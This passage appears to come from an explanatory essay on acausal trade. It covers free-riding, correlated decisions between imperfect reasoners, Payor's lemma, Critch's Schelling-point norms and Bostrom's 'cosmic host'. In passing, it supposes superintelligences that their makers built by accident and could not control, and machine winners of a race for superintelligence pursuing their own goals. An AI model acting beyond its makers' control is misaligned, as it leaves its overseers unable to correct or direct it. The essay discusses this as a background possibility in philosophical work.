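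The average is a million only if the simulated civilisations match real ones. With 10 bits of excess entropy, each real civilisation would have only about 1,000 observers. Even if everyone were generous, it would get back about a thousandth of what it gave.

A free-rider would still almost certainly be noticed, but it would have little to lose. Generosity would be worthwhile only if favours were worth over 1,000 times as much to recipients as to givers. With 20 bits of excess entropy, each real civilisation would be simulated only about once on average, and more than a third would never be simulated.

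Traders can avoid most of this inaccuracy by studying broad clusters of civilisations, but that makes it easier for individual members to free-ride. If a cluster has 1,000 members and traders reward all of them according to how generous the cluster is, one member that stops giving reduces the cluster's generosity by only 0.1 per cent.

Oesterheld's argument against free-riding applies to cluster members that reason alike. He imagines Dennis, a player in the donation game, who wonders whether the rational policy is "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". The other players have no reason to make an exception for Dennis. Another player, Dana, who reasoned as he does would make an exception for herself instead. Similarly, a civilisation that decides to rely on its cluster's generosity has evidence that similar members will do the same. This argument gives a causal decision theorist no reason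 to contribute if simulators can't tell it apart from the rest of its cluster.

A similar problem arises in Bostrom's example of a superintelligence that wants others to make cookies. If many superintelligences want cookies, others may make so many different kinds that this one gets the kinds it wants without offering anything in return. They can't all do this, because then nobody would have a reason to make cookies. But Bostrom thinks each might settle on only a tiny chance of offering anything in return, which would leave very little trade.

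Bostrom's solution is the exclusivity clause, under which a cookie counts only if someone made it specifically to trade with our superintelligence. One way to define this is to require one more cookie of the chosen kind than would exist if our superintelligence had wanted a different kind. If others would have made 100 such cookies anyway, it would need to find 101. Bostrom notes that the superintelligence's builders would still have to define precisely what would have happened in that other case.

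The clause could be hard to satisfy if others know only statistics. Suppose a distant superintelligence estimates that one agent in a billion wants a certain kind of cookie, and so makes some. It would have made the same estimate and the same number of cookies if our superintelligence had wanted something else. The clause would therefore rule out every cookie, including those made in the hope of trading with agents exactly like ours. The builders could avoid this by asking what would have happened if every superintelligence with the same design as ours had wanted something else, but they would then have to decide which designs counted as the same.

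### Reasoners who approximate differently

A more basic objection, made in a comment on Ngo's post and credited there to Sylvester Kollin, is that real agents will approximate an ideal decision theory in different ways. The objection concerns functional decision theory, which tells an agent to choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure is used. Two agents that use exactly the same procedure must logically make the same decision in the same problem. According to the objection, only exact copies could rely on this, and exact copies have nothing to trade.

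*FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* accepts that such an agent doesn't determine what another agent does if the two use different approximations. But the outputs of similar approximations may still be correlated. An updateless form of evidential decision theory takes this correlation into account, and recommends cooperating if the approximations are similar enough and both agents are approximating that theory. The objection therefore applies mainly to theories that require agents to follow exactly the same procedure.

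Even quite unreliable approximations can be similar enough to make giving worthwhile. Suppose Alice and Bob each try to work out whether an ideal reasoner would give. They have no idea of the answer at first, and each gets it right with probability r, independently of the other. Alice's decision to give then raises her probability that Bob gives by (2r − 1)². This is 64 percentage points if r is 0.9, but only 16 if r is 0.7. With the payoffs in the first example, she needs 33 points, so she should give if r is above about 0.79.

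The correlation is weaker if Alice is already confident of the answer. If she starts out 95 per cent sure that an ideal reasoner would give, and r is 0.9, her own decision raises her probability that Bob gives by only 25 points. Oesterheld illustrates the general effect with wet grass, which is normally evidence of rain, but not if you know a sprinkler has been on. Similarly, once Alice knows the ideal answer, her decision is little evidence of Bob's.

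Oesterheld also doubts that we correlate only with near-copies. Agents with very different minds can all use evidential decision theory, even if they have different values and estimate probabilities differently. But their choices correlate only if their reasons for acting are similar. If Alice gives only because she accepts superrationality, her choice is no evidence of what players who think superrationality is ridiculous will do.

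Another commenter on Ngo's post argues that exact simulations and formal proofs are unnecessary, because people cooperate every day using rough predictions of one another's behaviour. Rough predictions can support cooperation, but people can usually also learn from experience and respond to how others treat them, which distant civilisations cannot do with one another.

Some correlations might be negative, so that your cooperating would be evidence that other agents are less likely to cooperate. Oesterheld thinks this is unlikely to be common. If you learned that one randomly chosen agent had cooperated, you would normally raise your estimate of how many others do.

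Mathematics also limits how negative the correlations can be. If we record each agent's choice as 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, the average covariance between two of n agents can't be below −1/(4(n − 1)), but it can be as high as 1/4. With a billion agents, the sum of an average agent's covariances with all the others can't be below −1/4, but it can be as high as about 250 million. Oesterheld tentatively concludes that an agent unsure of the correlations should mostly plan for positive ones, since it can have far more influence if they are positive.

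Correlations can also give two agents unequal reasons to cooperate. Suppose there is a 9 per cent chance that A and B both cooperate, a 41 per cent chance that only A does, a 1 per cent chance that only B does and a 49 per cent chance that neither does. The probability that B cooperates is 18 per cent if A does and 2 per cent if A doesn't, a difference of 16 percentage points. The probability that A cooperates is 90 per cent if B does and 46 per cent if B doesn't, a difference of 44 points. The correlation therefore gives B more reason to cooperate than A.

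When each agent can give up 1 unit to provide the other with 4, cooperating is worthwhile only if it raises the other's probability of cooperating by more than 25 percentage points. So B should cooperate, but A should not. They could still trade if A gave up only 0.6 units, providing B with 2.4. A would then give up 0.6 units for an expected gain of 0.64, and B would give up 1 unit for an expected gain of about 1.07. To settle on such terms without communicating, both would need to estimate how much each one's cooperating raises the other's probability of cooperating.

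## Cooperating without an accurate distribution

Civilisations that never meet may be able to cooperate without working out how common each type of agent is. They might all discover the same rules of conduct by reasoning, or begin with a few partners who are easy to identify. In either case, a trader would still need to know something about which agents exist, but much less.

### Proofs instead of simulations

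Critch, who has proved theorems relevant to acausal trade, objects to the usual picture of two civilisations bargaining by simulating each other. Each simulation would have to include the other civilisation's simulation of the first, and so on without end. Civilisations can avoid this regress, and use far less computation, by reasoning about each other with arguments or formal proofs.

A result called Payor's lemma shows how this could work. Let x be the statement "everyone in the group cooperates", and let □x mean that there is a proof of x. Each member follows one rule: cooperate if there is a proof that □x → x, meaning that if a proof of x exists, x is true. Six steps then lead to cooperation:

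1. If x is true, it is true whether or not anyone can prove it, so x → (□x → x).
2. A proof of x would therefore provide a proof of □x → x. In symbols, □x → □(□x → x).
3. Because everyone follows the rule, □(□x → x) → x.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □x → x.
5. Steps 1 to 4 are a proof of □x → x, so □(□x → x).
6. By step 3, x is true, and everyone cooperates.

No agent has to simulate another. But step 3 holds only if every member follows the rule, and the members must be able to prove that they all do. Programs that can read one another's source code could check this, but distant civilisations would have to infer it from what they know about the agents that exist, which would not prove it.

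One commenter doubts that such proofs are the right model of acausal trade, because searching for them takes too much computation and nobody knows how to extend the results far beyond simple versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Another expects some traders to run simulations anyway, because each method of learning about others has diminishing returns, so a trader would probably combine several.

### Norms instead of separate bargains

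Critch also thinks bargaining with one civilisation at a time is inefficient. An agent that makes paperclips for one civilisation pleases only that civilisation, whereas many might reward it for something they all value, like the single favour in the earlier model that benefited all ten possible partners.

Critch expects the most widely shared values to include respect for boundaries. A boundary is anything that roughly separates what happens on one side from what happens on the other, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence or a national border. Respecting it means getting consent before crossing it. Nearly every living thing has boundaries, so a norm about them should be easier to agree on than a norm about following each season's fashions. Under this norm, a civilisation would need another's consent before spreading copies of itself or its ideas into the other's region. Civilisations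 could also agree on norms against trades that harm outsiders, and refuse to deal with those who break them.

One commenter asked why civilisations would settle on norms instead of merging their goals into a compromise utility function. Critch replied that they would need norms to merge. They would have to agree whether to add their utilities or multiply their gains, as the Nash solution does, and what to do about an agent that exaggerated its preferences to get a larger share.

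The same commenter pointed out that most of the traders might be superintelligences that their makers built by accident and could not control. It would be even harder to predict which norms these superintelligences would accept.

### Guessing what others would guess

*Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (Critch, 2026) explains in more detail how civilisations might identify the same norms. The explanation relies on focal points, also called Schelling points after the economist Thomas Schelling, which are options people choose when they need to match one another's choices but can't communicate. For example, two visitors who have agreed to meet in Paris tomorrow without setting a time or place might both go to the Eiffel Tower at noon. If both know that the city's phone network is down, they can be more confident of meeting than if one of them has lost a phone, because each knows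 that the other is guessing too.

Now suppose ten random strangers join the game and everyone tries to go where most of the others will. The most popular choice in a large group is easier to predict than any one person's choice. For example, if each person independently has a 60 per cent chance of preferring the Eiffel Tower to the only alternative, a majority will prefer it about 75 per cent of the time in a group of 11 and 98 per cent in a group of 101. As people become more confident, more of them are willing to walk to the tower, which makes everyone more confident still. Critch calls this the Schelling participation effect.

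However, a larger group only reduces the effect of chance. Someone who is wrong about which place is the favourite becomes more confident of the wrong answer as the group grows, like someone who runs a biased model many times.

Critch applies the idea to moral questions, such as whether stealing is good or bad. In this scenario, every intelligent civilisation answers the question separately, knowing that all of them are trying to give the most common answer. Here, "bad" means only that stealing counts against an action, not that it is always wrong. "Stealing" means taking resources across another agent's boundary without permission, in a way that upsets expectations about who controls them.

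Civilisations have a clear reason to discourage stealing, since they can't carry out long-term plans without some stable expectations about resources. A civilisation that flourishes while praising theft is much harder to describe, because its members would have to devote so much to guarding what they had. Anyone looking for the common answer to whether stealing is good or bad should notice this difference and expect others to notice it too, so Critch concludes that the answer would be "bad". The norm against stealing also applies between groups, and between groups of groups, so it should help civilisations grow large. Critch argues similarly that mutually beneficial trade is good.

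Simple arguments can still lead us to the wrong answer. Critch imagines that 10 per cent of civilisations answer "good" to some question for a simple reason, 20 per cent answer "bad" for a simple reason, and 70 per cent answer "good" for a reason too complicated for us to discover. We would probably guess "bad", although 80 per cent of civilisations answer "good".

### Whether other minds would find the same answer

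A reader from Paris thought first of the square in front of Notre-Dame, which is close to the main transport hub and contains the point from which France measures its roads. Suppose 70 per cent of a group are tourists who think of the Eiffel Tower and 30 per cent are Parisians who think of the cathedral. If everyone knows these figures, they can all meet at the tower. But a Parisian who believes most of the others are Parisians will go to the cathedral, so the players need to know the makeup of the group to find the focal point.

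Critch accepts that the answers to moral questions depend on which minds we include. One way to reduce this dependence is to start with any broad distribution of minds, ask which distribution each of those minds would choose, and average their choices. We could then repeat the process to see whether the result converges. Critch thinks it more likely than not that "stealing is bad" would remain the common answer in every round.

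A commenter objected that the process might end with minds that count only themselves. Suppose such minds make up 1 per cent of the original population, and the other 99 per cent, who are open-minded, always report those original figures. The open-minded share falls from 99 to 98.01 per cent in the first round, to half after 68 rounds, and eventually to almost nothing. Critch replied that civilisations survive and grow better when their members take account of one another. That is a reason to expect few self-centred minds at the start, but in this example starting with fewer would only slow the decline.

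Other comments question how Critch frames the problem:

- **Insiders and outsiders.** A civilisation that prospers by robbing its neighbours might see stealing from insiders and stealing from outsiders as separate questions, and answer "bad" to the first and "good" to the second. Critch replies that the neighbours belong to a larger system, which theft between its members would damage.
- **Civilisations that never meet.** Theft can damage a larger system only if its members affect one another. One commenter saw no argument for applying the norm to civilisations with no causal contact, though they might extend it from habit. Critch expects the distinction between causal and acausal cases to disappear eventually, but the commenter asked whether anything favours civilisations that extend the norm in this way.
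- **Civilisations that never ask.** Wei Dai, who originally proposed updateless decision theory, imagines a civilisation made up of countless agents that all serve one superintelligence. It might constantly move resources between them without permission because asking would waste time, and never think of stealing as a moral issue.

Wei Dai also doubted that other civilisations would be trying to agree on the same questions as us. Critch answered that *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* doesn't assume this, because it considers only what they would say if they were trying to agree. This defends the argument about morality but makes it less useful to a trader, who needs to know what others will actually do.

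Critch also distinguishes recognising a norm from following it. In some communities Critch has known, everyone would have said that the expected answer about sex before marriage was "bad", yet most people were having it. Suppose the payoffs from keeping some norm match those of Alice and Bob's gifts, so an evidential trader should keep it only if doing so raises its estimate of the share of civilisations that keep it by more than 33 percentage points. If 80 per cent of civilisations recognise the norm and half of those would act on it for the same reasons as the trader, the trader's decision can raise the estimate by up to 40 points. If only a quarter of them would, it can raise the estimate by at most 20 points, so the trader should not keep the norm.

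### Starting with a small group

Another proposal, which its author credits largely to a conversation with Ngo, would postpone guessing about very unfamiliar minds. A superintelligence that wants to please distant agents has to decide whose wishes to consider. These agents might want it to look after humans or octopuses, or they might be crystal people who care only that nobody breaks rocks. The author suggests that the superintelligence begin with a small group of likely traders that most of the group's members would also choose as the obvious place to start.

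For example, the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics implies that a race to build superintelligence would have different winners in different branches. A group of humans would win in some branches, and a machine with its own goals would win in others. The winners would share all their history up to the start of the race, so each could guess fairly well who the others were and what they wanted. They could also use the quantum weights of the branches to decide how much each winner should count. Their goals could still differ enough to make trade worthwhile.

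Once the winners had settled their terms, they could act as a coalition and look for a wider group to trade with. They might first include branches that separated earlier in history, then worlds with different physical facts. The author expects each step to be harder than the last, because the members would find it harder to agree on where the next group begins and to predict what increasingly alien minds want. At the extreme, they might try to trade with beings in a world where 2 + 2 = 5, though the author has no idea how to please them.

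The members must draw the boundary of each group in nearly the same place. Suppose one winner includes every branch that separated from its own within the past 100 years, while another includes only those that separated within the past 10. If their branches separated 50 years ago, the first will do favours for the second and get nothing back. The start of a race may be an obvious place to draw the boundary, but historians could disagree about when the race started.

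In the same discussion, someone else suggested that a superintelligence should simply be kind to all weaker agents, since the roughly 10²² stars it could reach would leave room for everyone. The person who made the small-group proposal agreed that there was room for humans and mosquitoes, but said there might not be room for everything that some distant mind might count as an agent, or for agents that don't yet exist.

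### Guessing the norms of powerful agents

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) considers how a civilisation should act if it suspects that far more powerful agents exist but knows almost nothing about them. His "cosmic host" is the group of agents whose preferences and agreements dominate on the largest scale. They might be galaxy-spanning civilisations, superintelligences, the creators of a simulation we live in, or gods. Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists, because it could arise in several ways.

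The host's members might share norms because advanced societies tend to develop similar values. Even if their values differed, they might coordinate by predicting one another. For instance, one member might want us to behave a certain way because it expects another member to model our behaviour and respond to it. The host could therefore influence what happens in regions that none of its members can reach.

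With no messages from the host, we would have to guess its norms from our own moral thinking. Bostrom suggests imagining how an issue would look to a disinterested observer, or to one with a different evolutionary history. We could also keep our options open until we, or a superintelligence we build, understand more. Oesterheld similarly advises learning before acting. But waiting works only if those who later learn the norms are willing to follow them. Some of our self-interested reasons for following them may disappear once we know more, just as Alice's evidential reason to give disappears when she opens Bob's envelope.

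Even if we knew every member's preferences, we might not know their norms, because the host might give every civilisation an equal say or give a larger say to those that are older or control more energy. Bostrom thinks we should not insist on whichever scheme seems fairest to us.

He also warns against assuming that a new superintelligence can simply pursue its own goals because many others have the same ones. If each wants rewards for itself, a newcomer that wants the same doesn't benefit the others. They may care less about what a newcomer wants than about how cooperative it is and how easily they can satisfy it. Humans, for example, would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of a hundred, so satisfying them would leave a great deal for others. A civilisation could make itself cooperative and easy to satisfy without knowing who its partners were.

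A critical essay from 2026 identifies five assumptions in Bostrom's argument, each depending on those before it:

1. **Rationality:** we can use some form of rationality to understand superintelligences and alien civilisations.
2. **Coordination:** at least some of them can coordinate on a large scale.
3. **Preferences:** they have stable preferences about what happens across the universe.
4. **Normativity:** we have moral or self-interested reasons to respect some of those preferences.
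5. **Discoverability:** a superintelligence could find out what they are.

The critic does not assign probabilities to these assumptions. But if each were 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, the probability of all five would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent.

Several of them are open to doubt. Octopuses cope well with their environment, but their intelligence has not led to anything like human technology, so alien minds may not reason in ways we would recognise. Some advanced civilisations might have no interest in distant regions, hide, or stay dormant for billions of years until a colder universe makes computing more efficient. If most were like this, the host would represent only a minority. And if a few members could force the rest to obey, the result would be domination instead of a shared norm. The critic considers coordination between civilisations that only predict one another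 especially speculative, because very different minds might use different decision theories.

The critic also suggests norms that reflective, cooperative agents might share, such as keeping accurate beliefs, giving weight to everyone whose welfare matters, preventing extreme suffering, and avoiding irreversible decisions. These are more specific than Bostrom's advice to be humble, but a trader still needs to know how many civilisations are reflective and cooperative.

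### How much a trader still has to know

All these approaches rely on claims about the population. A norm is focal only for minds that notice the same things and expect others to notice them. The winners of a race for superintelligence may have good grounds for such expectations because they share a history. Across the wider population of all intelligent civilisations, the expectations rest mainly on theories about what a civilisation needs to survive and grow.

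Checking whether most civilisations recognise a norm takes far less information than estimating the share of every type. Suppose a trader simulates 25 independent histories and accepts a norm if at least 18 of the resulting civilisations recognise it. The norm would pass about 89 per cent of the time if 80 per cent of all civilisations recognised it, but only 2 per cent of the time if half did. Measuring the share of a very rare type can take millions of times as many runs. The smaller survey still needs an accurate model, and it counts civilisations equally, so it could miss a rich minority that rejects the norm.

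It also tests only the norms that someone has thought to ask about. One of Critch's commenters imagines that, for some reason we don't know, most civilisations might hate logarithmic spirals. A civilisation that had studied only its own moral philosophy might never think to ask about spirals.
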